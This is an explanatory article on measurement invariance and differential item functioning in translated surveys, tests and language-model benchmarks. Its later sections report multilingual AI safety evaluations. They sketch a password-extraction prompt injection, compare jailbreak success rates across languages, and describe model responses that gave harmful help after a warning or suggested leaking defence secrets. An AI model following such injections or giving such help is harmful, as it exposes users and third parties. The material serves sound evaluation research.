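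The French and English versions of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire had the same unit but different zero points, so they had metric invariance but not scalar invariance. Some researchers also test for *strict* invariance, which requires errors of equal size, but comparing averages does not require it.

To test configural invariance, researchers need a scale with at least four items, or a second scale in the same model. With only three items, a one-factor model has six parameters (three loadings and three error variances) to fit to six values (three variances and three covariances). It therefore normally fits the data perfectly, whether or not the items measure the same thing.

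### Judging the fit

Adding restrictions nearly always makes a model fit worse, so researchers have to decide how much worse is acceptable. They used to rely on a chi-square test of whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce. In large samples, even trivial differences between countries make the restricted model fail this test.

Most researchers now use the *comparative fit index* (CFI). It compares a model's excess misfit, meaning misfit beyond what chance would produce, with that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 means no excess misfit, and a CFI of 0.90 means that a tenth of the baseline's excess misfit remains. By convention, a level of invariance holds if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01 from the next less strict level.

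The convention comes largely from simulations that Fang Fang Chen published in 2007. *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons* gives her cutoffs for samples of more than 300 people per group. Besides the CFI, they cover two indices on which higher values mean worse fit. The root mean square error of approximation should rise by less than 0.015, and the standardized root mean square residual by less than 0.03 in the test of loadings and less than 0.01 in the test of intercepts.

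These cutoffs apply to model fit, but researchers usually want to know how wrong a comparison of countries would be. A drop of 0.02 in the CFI might accompany a false difference between countries of 0.1 or of 0.5. Leitgöb and colleagues point to simulations and other robustness checks that estimate how much non-invariance a particular comparison can tolerate.

The sample sizes also determine when researchers can run the test. Cognitive interviews need few people, so projects can run them while still revising the questions. Behr and colleagues note that most large cross-national surveys do not pretest their questionnaires on enough people in every country for a statistical test of equivalence. Researchers usually have to wait for data from the main survey, and by then it is too late to change a translation. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review suggesting that only a very small share of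 comparative studies in the social sciences tested for invariance at all, though they say such tests have become much more common.

### Human values in 25 countries

The European Social Survey measures ten basic values, including power, security and hedonism, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read 21 short portraits of people, one of which begins "It is important to him to be rich", and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) tested this scale on 47,537 respondents in 25 countries, with samples ranging from 579 in Iceland to 3,026 in the Czech Republic.

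He could not separate all ten values in any country, because some pairs correlated too strongly. He found between five and eight distinct values, depending on the country. For the comparison, he used a seven-value model that had worked in 20 countries in the survey's previous round. This model merges power with achievement, for example.

| Level | Countries | Result | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 25 | Failed, because the seven values were not distinct in 11 countries | – |
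| Configural | 14 | Passed | 0.914 |
| Metric | 14 | Passed | 0.903 |
| Scalar | 14 | Failed | 0.794 |

Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered CFI by 0.011, marginally more than the conventional limit. Davidov still accepted equal loadings (metric invariance) because the model fitted well overall. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered CFI by another 0.109, about ten times the limit, and more than doubled the excess misfit. On these results, a researcher can compare how values relate to age or voting across the 14 countries, but can't say whether Swedes value security more than Poles do. To compare levels like these, Davidov suggests testing smaller sets of countries, such as France and Belgium, which share the same eight values.

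Great Britain and Ireland were among the 11 countries where the seven-value model failed. The survey's source questionnaire is in English, so a translation error is unlikely to explain the failure there. Davidov suspects the scale is too short. The survey cut it from 40 portraits to 21, which left only two for most values.

A country that fits the model in one round may not fit it in the next. Nineteen countries fitted it in the first round and took part again two years later, but only 11 of them fitted it the second time. Comparing a country with its own earlier results was easier. Scalar invariance between the two rounds held in all 19 countries, although Davidov first had to adjust the model in ten of them. He could therefore compare averages over time, and found that values had barely changed, with only 3 of 122 averages shifting by more than 0.2.

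### Comparing averages without full invariance

Full scalar invariance is rare in cross-national surveys, so statisticians have developed ways to compare averages without it.

Under *partial invariance*, researchers let items that work differently in some countries have their own intercepts or loadings there. At least two items per factor must have the same intercepts and loadings in every country. In the immigration example, researchers would give the statement about families a separate intercept in the second country, and would find from the other three statements that attitudes are the same in both.

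This solution assumes that as few statements as possible work differently between the countries. The same averages would arise if attitudes in the second country were 0.4 higher and the other three statements all had intercepts 0.4 too low. Researchers prefer the first explanation because it needs one exception instead of three. That is reasonable when most items work properly, but it gives the wrong answer if a translator made three statements harsher and left one alone. Simulation studies have produced conflicting results on whether two stable items are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite two that found they are not and a later, more detailed one that found they are under various conditions.

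When a survey covers many countries, checking every item by hand is slow and partly subjective. The *alignment method*, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014, automates the work. It starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. Software then searches for the country averages and variances that leave as few differences in loadings and intercepts as possible, accepting a few large differences to avoid many small ones. The result fits the data exactly as well as the configural model.

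As a rule of thumb, alignment works if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. A four-item scale used in 20 countries has 160 loadings and intercepts, so fewer than 32 should differ. Leitgöb and colleagues, who include both inventors of the method, add that it has worked when half of them differed. Its success depends on whether the pattern with the fewest differences is the true one, which researchers can't check from the answers alone.

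Another approach, *Bayesian approximate invariance*, lets every loading and intercept vary slightly between countries. It suits scales with many small differences that cancel out. If a few of the differences are large, the method pulls them towards the average and distorts the others.

### The dispute over non-invariance

Some researchers think the tests reject too many useful scales. The political scientist Christian Welzel has argued this for at least a decade, to defend his work with Ronald Inglehart on values around the world. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, complains that scholars discard scales for lacking "internal coherence" even when they have strong "external linkages", meaning that the scales correlate as expected with other things.

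*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) attributes much non-invariance to the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. If nearly everyone in a country agrees with a statement, the answers cluster at the top of the scale and have little room to vary with the answers to other items.

This effect can be strong with yes-or-no questions. If 50% of people say yes to one question and 65% to another, the correlation between their answers cannot exceed 0.73. If the shares are 80% and 95%, the limit falls to 0.46. Loadings depend on these correlations, so they can differ between two countries even if people in both understand the questions in exactly the same way.

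Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These treat each answer as a rough reading of a continuous opinion, so they can detect a strong relationship even when answers crowd at one end. This is a good reply to the arithmetic, because crowded answers are a reason to distrust the standard model, which treats a rating from 1 to 7 as a continuous number, but not to stop testing. The two sides may disagree less on this point than it seems, since Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) especially criticize the standard version of the method in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*.

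Welzel and colleagues also argue that non-invariance does little harm in practice. Their evidence is the Emancipative Values Index, a measure of support for personal freedom and equal opportunities, which predicts other variables well despite being non-invariant. Meuleman and colleagues object that such correlations are evidence only if the scores are comparable.

The immigration example supports the objection. Adding 0.1 to everyone's score in the second country leaves all correlations within that country unchanged. Across fifty countries whose true averages range over two or three points, an error of 0.1 would hardly affect correlations either. A scale can therefore correlate strongly with external measures and still show a false difference between two countries. Bias can also produce such correlations. If people in poorer countries were more inclined to agree with any statement, an index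 built from agreement would correlate with national wealth for that reason alone. Correlations with external measures are better evidence for a broad pattern across many countries than for one country ranking above another.

Researchers also disagree about whether the items have to correlate at all. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up people's units of beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine, because the total is what the researcher means by consumption. Welzel and colleagues think of their values index in this way. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group has not given enough theoretical reasons for doing so and ignores how much harder it makes checking the instrument. The alcohol total is comparable across countries only if "a glass of wine" means the same amount in each. When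 the items need not correlate, factor analysis can't test this, so researchers have to rely on other evidence.

Finally, Welzel and colleagues argue that individual errors matter less in country averages. This is true of random errors, which cancel out when researchers average over thousands of people. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a mild translation, because the translation shifts all the country's answers in the same direction.

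### Simple averages and adjusted scores

Bratt checked how much the dispute matters for real data. He used three European Social Survey questions on social trust (such as whether most people can be trusted) and three on political trust (such as trust in parliament), with data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries from 2002 to 2024. Scalar invariance did not hold across countries. With alignment, fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differed for social trust, but between 20% and 41% did for political trust.

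He then compared each country's simple average with its score from the alignment method, which adjusts for these differences. In every round, the correlation between the two across countries was at least 0.994 for social trust and 0.983 for political trust. Either method would therefore give nearly the same rough ranking of European countries by trust.

This is good evidence that failing a scalar test doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison, but it has limits. The alignment scores are estimates that depend on the assumption that exceptions are few. If a bias affects all the items together, neither method will detect it and their results will still agree. Bratt also points out that a correlation of 0.98 is possible even if one or two countries have large errors. When he followed single countries over time, he found such a case in Belgium, where the correlation between simple averages and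 alignment scores for political trust was only 0.786. Simple averages also made the results look more certain than the alignment scores did.

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. *The Mismeasure of Culture*, another critique of current practice, traces invariance standards to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals. An error of 0.1 can decide whether someone just below a cutoff gets a job or a university place. When comparing two countries' averages, the same error is unimportant if they differ by a whole point but serious if they differ by 0.15.

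### What a pass or a failure leaves open

Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Bratt tested this claim using a known change in how the survey was conducted. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People may report more trust when an interviewer is listening, and reported trust in those nine countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after. There was no such drop in the countries that kept interviewers.

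The invariance test did not detect the change. Among the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, 18.3% of the loadings and intercepts for political trust differed in the tenth round, compared with 27.1% in the round before and 23.0% in the round after. The share for social trust was also lowest in the tenth round. The countries chose their own method, so trust could in principle have fallen in those nine for another reason. But a drop that appears with the questionnaires and disappears when interviewers return is more likely an effect of the method. Such an effect is a case of all the intercepts shifting together, and it contradicts the word "guarantees".

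A pass also does not rule out construct bias, because the analysis covers only the items on the questionnaire and can't reveal missing ones. A Western questionnaire on filial piety that leaves out financial support for parents could still pass in a comparison of Chinese and Western respondents.

A failure does not show its cause, which may be a poor translation, a cultural difference, a faulty source question, too few items, or answers crowded at the end of the scale. Behr and colleagues say that statistical procedures identify problems without explaining them, with the possible exception of multilevel models that include characteristics of the countries. Such a model can show, for example, that an item's intercept is higher in richer countries. That narrows the possible causes, but rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways. The models also need data from many countries. Behr and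 colleagues give 20 as a common minimum, while Leitgöb and colleagues mention 30 and 50.

Behr and colleagues therefore recommend asking respondents what they had in mind. In the International Social Survey Programme, for example, people in the United States and Canada supported civil disobedience less than people in Germany and Spain. Follow-up questions in a web survey showed that the North Americans more often associated the term with violence, so they were partly answering a different question. But the Germans and Spaniards also trusted their politicians less, a real difference that could make civil disobedience seem more justified. Both effects contributed to the gap, and they could not have been separated using the ratings alone.

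## Finding items that shift in translation

When two versions of a test are not comparable, its developers need to know which questions to repair. One test question asked whether a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live in the mountains, the woods, the sea or the desert. The Swedish version translated "webbed feet" as "swimming feet", which gave the answer away. *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item Functioning* (Gierl, Rogers and Klinger, 1999) takes this example from Hambleton to explain *differential item functioning* (DIF). An item shows DIF when people from different groups answer it differently despite having the same level of the construct being measured.

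DIF compares people at the same level, which distinguishes it from a real difference between groups. If Swedish pupils know more about animals, they will do better on the bird question and on most other animal questions. The bird question has DIF if Swedish pupils do better on it than English-speaking pupils who know just as much about animals.

Even a question that shows DIF may not be faulty. Many researchers use "item bias" as another name for DIF, but Gierl and colleagues reserve it for cases where something irrelevant to the construct causes the difference, such as the clue in "swimming feet". They call the difference *item impact* if it reflects knowledge the test is supposed to measure, as it might if Swedish pupils had had more lessons on seabirds. Statistics can detect DIF, but people who know the subject and both cultures have to judge whether it is bias or impact.

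### Ability and difficulty

*Item response models* describe how the chance of a correct answer depends on the person and the item. The simplest, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each person an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose a person has ability 0 and translation raises an item's difficulty from 0 to 1. Their chance falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. For a stronger person with ability 2, the same change lowers the chance from 88% to 73%. Because the loss in percentage points depends on the person's ability, researchers usually report the change in difficulty, which is measured in units called *logits* and is one logit here.

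A fall in ability from 0 to −1 would also lower the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 27%. It takes more than one item to tell lower ability from a bad translation, because a less able group does worse on every item, not just the badly translated one.

The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's *discrimination*, which is how sharply the item separates strong from weak respondents. The three-parameter model adds the chance of guessing correctly.

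### Anchor items

The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Software therefore has to fix the zero point, often by setting the average difficulty to zero. If researchers analyse each language separately, each version gets its own zero point. They put the versions on one scale using *anchor items*, which they assume are equally difficult in both languages.

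Suppose four questions all have difficulty 0 in the source version, and translation makes only the fourth harder, by one unit.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difficulty in the target version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate with the average set to zero | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| After anchoring on question 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After anchoring on question 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

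If researchers use question 1 as the anchor, they add 0.25 to every estimate and recover the true difficulties. If they use question 4, they subtract 0.75, which makes the three sound questions seem to have become easier and hides the flaw in question 4.

Choosing anchors is therefore circular, because researchers need to know which items are stable before they can test for stability. They often start with all the items as anchors, remove those that seem to shift, and repeat until the set stops changing. This works if most items are stable or if the shifts roughly cancel out. Partial invariance requires much the same assumption for a whole scale.

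The Mantel-Haenszel method, a common test for DIF, needs no item response model but has the same weakness. It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer at each total score and combines the results. The total score is the anchor, so if many items favour one group, the method matches people whose abilities differ.

### Hebrew questions in Russian

Israel's university entrance test is written in Hebrew and translated into several other languages. Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999), in *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, used the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare its verbal questions with their Russian translations. They found differential item functioning (DIF) in 34% of the items. It was most common in analogies (65%), where it mostly favoured the Russian speakers, followed by sentence completions (45%).

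A panel of translators suggested reasons for the DIF in each item, mainly changes in word difficulty, format or content, and differences in cultural relevance. In *Translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests* (2020), an interview with the translation company cApStAn, Allalouf explains why short items are so vulnerable. A multiple-choice analogy may contain only ten words, so translating one rare Hebrew word into a common Russian one can make the item much easier. In a reading passage, the context reduces the influence of any single word. Sentence completions are difficult for a different reason: the translator usually has to change the sentence structure.

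The panel already knew the results it was explaining, and people can often find a plausible reason for a difference once they know it exists. Predicting differences is a harder test of their understanding. Drummond (2011), in *Predicting Differential Item Functioning in Cross-Lingual Testing*, asked bilingual professionals to predict DIF in Kyrgyz and Russian versions of a university scholarship test. Their predictions had a modest positive correlation with the statistical results, but they could not consistently say which language group a difference would favour, except on sentence completions. The test's developers relied on reviews of this kind and did not usually check for DIF statistically.

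Statistics can show which items shift, but without a good review they may not show why. Gierl and colleagues compared English-speaking and French-speaking pupils on tests for sixth-graders in Alberta, Canada, and found differential item functioning (DIF) in 7 mathematics items and 26 social studies items. Three reviewers traced only 2 of the mathematics items and 6 of the social studies items to translation. They compared the English originals with back-translations of the French, so they may have missed errors that the back-translators had repaired. Other items may have had DIF because the two groups had learned different things, a possibility the study did not examine.

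Developers can drop items with DIF or try to repair them, since dropping too many leaves too few anchors. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018), a panel of translators and researchers revised 37 of the Russian items, which new examinees then answered. DIF decreased in 27 items (significantly in 12) and increased in eight (significantly in two). Items chosen for extreme results tend to look less extreme when retested, even if unchanged, so the revisions probably caused only some of the 27 decreases. The eight increases are a reason to retest revised items.

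### Language models as respondents

Researchers can run the same analysis on a benchmark for language models by treating each model as a respondent. In a human study, the Hebrew and Russian speakers are different people, who may differ in schooling as well as language. A model can answer every language version of a question in separate sessions, without remembering the others as a bilingual person would. The groups then consist of the same models and differ only in the language of the prompt.

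Anchors are still necessary, because a model can be much less able in one language than in another. If a model does worse on every question in Swahili, its Swahili may be poor or the translations may be uniformly poor, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. An accurate translation can also make an item harder for models but not for people, for example by using a word that every Swahili speaker knows but that was rare in the models' training data. DIF among models is therefore not evidence that people would find the same item harder.

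Researchers can look for suspicious items by comparing a single model's answers in two languages. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 about 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, in English and in Spanish translations from two machine translation tools. With one tool, GPT-4 answered 69 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Spanish. Two experts found translation problems in 59 of them. In one, the tool had turned the English painter John Constable into "Juan Alguacil", using the Spanish word for "constable". After people corrected the translations, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly.

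The paper's counts also imply that 21 questions showed the opposite pattern, with a wrong answer in English and a right one in Spanish. Translation may have made some of these easier, as in the Swedish bird question, but others were probably luck. When a question becomes harder for most of a hundred models, chance is a much less likely explanation.

### Mathematics questions in eleven languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, analysed two translated benchmarks this way. One is a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The other is Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, from which they used seven languages and six subject areas. They fitted item response models separately to each language, and for Global MMLU also to each subject area.

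Kendall's W measured how similar the order of the items was across languages. It is 1 if the items fall in the same order in every language, for example from easiest to hardest. If the orders are unrelated, it averages about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

| | Mathematics | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Questions per language | 250 | 400 |
| Agreement on difficulty (W) | 0.544 | 0.514 to 0.659, depending on subject |
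| Agreement on discrimination (W) | 0.185 | 0.134 to 0.319, depending on subject |
| Tested questions with DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in either direction | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The rankings of questions by difficulty were moderately similar across languages. For mathematics, a W of 0.544 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between two languages' rankings. The correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu.

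A question's discrimination, meaning how well it separated strong models from weak ones, correlated at only about 0.10 between languages. Imprecise estimates don't explain this, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination in the same language with each half, the results correlated at 0.61.

This matters when shortening a test, because items are often kept for their high discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that about ten well-chosen prompts could replace several complete safety benchmarks. A selection made in English may work less well in another language. On Global MMLU, researchers selected half of the questions using data from one language, then used them to rank new models in another. The median correlation with the full-test rankings was 0.88 when they selected questions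 with the one-parameter model and 0.78 with the two-parameter model, which takes discrimination into account.

Dhar and colleagues anchored the DIF test on the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, then tested the rest against English. Swahili had the most DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the most on mathematics.

The procedure is circular because it uses the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other questions. The percentages also exclude the anchors, which are the most stable questions. In mathematics, 48.3% of the 187 tested questions is about 90 questions, or 36% of the whole benchmark if none of the 63 anchors shifted. That is still a large share, but the models may be less independent than a hundred pupils would be, because many freely available models are variants of a few base models. This can make chance differences look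 significant.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable than others, and the difficulty rankings support this, with agreement averaging 0.647 for science and medicine and 0.564 for the other subjects. Yet STEM subjects had the highest share of DIF, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. Both results can be true because, when questions range from very easy to very hard, many can become noticeably easier or harder without changing rank. Shifts are also easier to detect in questions that some models get right and others get wrong, and the science questions may have included more of these. Developers therefore can't assume that science questions are safe to translate without checking them.

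All the models were small by current standards, with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models probably understand Swahili and Telugu better, so some of the shifts might be smaller or disappear for them. Mistranslations would remain but might be harder to find, because a question that every model answers correctly in both languages provides no information about DIF.

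The results are also a reason for caution about studies that assume translation leaves difficulty unchanged. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *The Masked Advantage*, which compares English with 13 other languages on about 80 models. The models did better in English on general questions. On questions about local culture, performance in the local language was better than that gap would predict in 98% of model-language combinations. The researchers conclude that models can access local knowledge more easily through the local language.

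But the general questions had been translated from English, and the cultural questions into English. If translation tends to make questions harder, it would have lowered scores in the local language on the general questions and in English on the cultural ones, which would produce the same pattern. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, but even accurate translations can change a question's difficulty.

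### A safety benchmark

In a safety benchmark, a safe response counts as the correct answer, so "ability" means a model's tendency to respond safely, and a difficult prompt is one to which even fairly safe models respond unsafely (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026). That tendency may not be a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that scored well on two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on another that tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. "Ability" on a benchmark of harmful prompts may therefore largely reflect how strict a model is.

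Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested a safety benchmark for DIF. They used MultiJail, which has 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages. They ran 16 models at up to four settings each, which gave 61 configurations, and sent every prompt ten times, for 1.9 million responses. A model judge, GPT-5.2, scored the responses. Their item response model depends on the gap between two sums:

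(model's safety + its deviation in this language) − (prompt's difficulty in English + language's general difficulty + prompt's own shift)

The last term is the DIF. When it is positive, models respond unsafely to the prompt more often than the prompt's difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty would predict.

The usual method of removing unstable items until the rest agree left no anchors, because no sufficiently informative prompt was stable in all ten languages. The researchers instead chose the 40 prompts that differed least from English on average. They tested this method on simulated data in which half of the prompts had shifted. Only 4% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts when equal numbers had become harder and easier, but 60% were when all the shifted prompts had become harder, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The method is least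 reliable when most prompts that shift in translation do so in the same direction.

In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set had a positive shift larger than the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Which prompts stand out depends partly on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with another reference language, the lists of the 100 largest shifts shared, on average, a little over half of their entries.

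The largest shifts came from a prompt about how to "hot-wire" a car, which means starting it without a key. A native speaker found that the Bengali version asked how to warm a car up. Only 43% of responses to it counted as safe. Some models may have been answering a harmless question, in which case the result is weak evidence of how safe they are in Bengali.

Speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the quality of 945 translated prompts, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in shifts. They also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme shifts and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for a person's Social Security number, an American identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. The speakers did not classify well-translated prompts that had stayed stable, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusually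 high.

The scoring may also have contributed. GPT-5.2 and two other model judges disagreed about whether a response was safe in 17.7% of cases for the 100 largest shifts and 9.8% for the rest. The difference is too small to explain most of the shifts, but scoring by model judges is a source of DIF that multiple-choice tests do not have.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues propose using the shifts to find prompts that need repair. This can help reviewers decide where to start, but it would miss most of the bad translations in MultiJail. Of the 40 translations that native speakers rated poor or unintelligible, only six were among the 50 largest shifts, compared with about two expected by chance. The method also can't check locally written prompts, since they have no version in another language to compare them with.

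## A ten-language safety test built by translation

Governments have also tested models with translated safety prompts. In the months before February 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They wanted to learn how to test safeguards across languages, and they kept unusually detailed notes on what went wrong in each language.

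### Prompts, models and raters

The participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. The exercise covered English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. It included five categories of harm: privacy, non-violent crime, violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

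The prompts came from three existing benchmarks. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, was in English. The jailbreaking prompts from CyberSecEval were also in English and were *prompt injections*. A typical one gives the model a secret password and an order not to reveal it, then tries to extract the password. The third benchmark, AnswerCarefully, was in Japanese.

The two models tested were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), according to the first account of the exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Both are now old, so the lessons about method remain more useful than the scores.

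Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A model judged whether each response was acceptable and, separately, whether it was a refusal. A response could be acceptable without being a refusal, for example if it gave facts without encouraging a crime. People who knew the language then rated the same responses, and their ratings overrode the model's when the two differed.

The set of prompts varied by language. For example, the Cantonese and Farsi sets contained no prompt injections, the category in which safeguards were weakest. A lower average in one language may therefore partly reflect a harder mix of prompts.

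### The translation rules

The translators had five written rules:

- Leave gibberish, such as ciphers, as it is.
- Leave computer code, commands and file names as they are.
- Leave proper names, such as "Jane Smith", as they are.
- Leave numerals as they are.
- Leave technical terms in English unless the team is sure of the official term. The guidelines warn against turning "artificial intelligence" into something like "fake wisdom".

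All five are about what to leave alone. None covers a prompt that makes no sense in the target country.

Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese and Farsi versions with Microsoft's Bing Translator, and a native speaker then corrected the output. The Cantonese needed heavy editing because the tool kept producing Mandarin. For Telugu, a single native speaker corrected a machine translation and rated all the responses. The Telugu versions of the Japanese prompts were made from an English translation, so any mistake in the English carried over. Survey teams try to avoid this by having every translator work from the source text.

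### Results by language

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. There was no uniform gap between English and the other languages. French was within about one percentage point of English overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injections.

English scored surprisingly low on privacy, about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how poorly English did, since the best of nine scores tends to be high partly by luck.

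The clearest weakness outside English was prompt injection. In the Japanese team's tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If language made no difference, the cases should have split about evenly.

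Models often replied in a different language from the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Neither model often replied entirely in Cantonese, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English. A safety score for Telugu can therefore be based mostly on English replies.

### Disagreement between the judge and people

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that the automated scores looked fairly comparable across languages until people reviewed them. The automated judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. They disagreed most often when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

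The Japanese team published its counts for the MLCommons prompts, which show how much this can change a result.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable, according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The human raters agreed whenever the judge called a response unacceptable, but the judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable responses and nearly two-thirds of the second's. Using the judge alone would have given the first model an unsafe response rate of 10% instead of 20%. Weak Japanese is unlikely to be the only reason the judge missed so many, because 62% of the outputs on these prompts were in English.

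The true disagreement between the judge and human raters may be larger. The Japanese team notes that its raters could see the judge's verdict and the name of the model, which may have drawn them towards the judge's answer. The human labels are also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they rated a response again.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a later benchmark for South Asian languages, found moderate agreement between its judge, GPT-4o, and 18 bilingual raters. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.63 across languages, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases. But giving partial credit for near misses raised overall agreement only from 0.64 to 0.67, so there must also have been many clearer disagreements.

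### The failures as forms of bias

Many of the privacy prompts ask about private individuals in Japan. One asks whether a named pupil at a Japanese high school is Ainu, a member of an indigenous minority. Few Telugu speakers would ask this. The Telugu version spelled such names in Telugu script, despite the rule, and one model garbled the pupil's name and school into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School". In Cantonese, the models had trouble working out whom a name referred to and sometimes gave completely irrelevant answers, which can pass as safe because they disclose nothing.

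This is *item bias*, because it affects the prompts that contain names. Since those prompts cluster in one category, they can shift the whole privacy score, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the problem. The models recognise romanised names more easily in English, so unfamiliar spellings in other languages might help explain why English did worse on privacy. They can't be the whole explanation, since French uses the same alphabet and also did better than English.

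Another prompt tested whether a model would reproduce T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" in breach of copyright. The Canadian team had translated the prompt for Hong Kong readers but judged the responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that refused to supply the poem there would be too strict. This too is item bias, and rewording the prompt would not remove it. The team would have to choose a poem still under copyright in Canada and decide in advance which country the Cantonese version was for, because a language does not determine which law applies.

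Indirect refusals were hard to score. The participants observed that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi often avoid a flat "no", which would seem impolite. In Farsi, the model might explain the problem or suggest a legal alternative before declining, and the judge missed refusals that came later in the response. This is *method bias*, since the same scoring procedure works less well for languages that phrase refusals differently. It affects refusal rates more than safety scores, because a polite refusal can still count as acceptable.

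The judge also missed a Swahili refusal that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"), which is as direct as the English, so politeness does not explain every missed refusal. Indirect wording can also be a weakness. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but disagreed only subtly in Farsi, saying that girls could benefit from schooling. Both answers were acceptable under the guidelines. Whether they are equally safe depends on how Farsi speakers would read the milder one, which the exercise did not test.

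The judge's poor handling of regional context is also method bias. The Canadian team reports that the judge failed to recognise that some apparently private information is deliberately public. The judge also accepted a Farsi response in which the model refused to disclose defence secrets but then recommended passing on such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram.

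The scoring could also reward incompetence. The Telugu rater marked many responses as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt, and some were barely readable. Models produce more nonsense in languages they handle poorly, so counting nonsense as safe favours those languages. Their safety scores may be inflated until the models improve.

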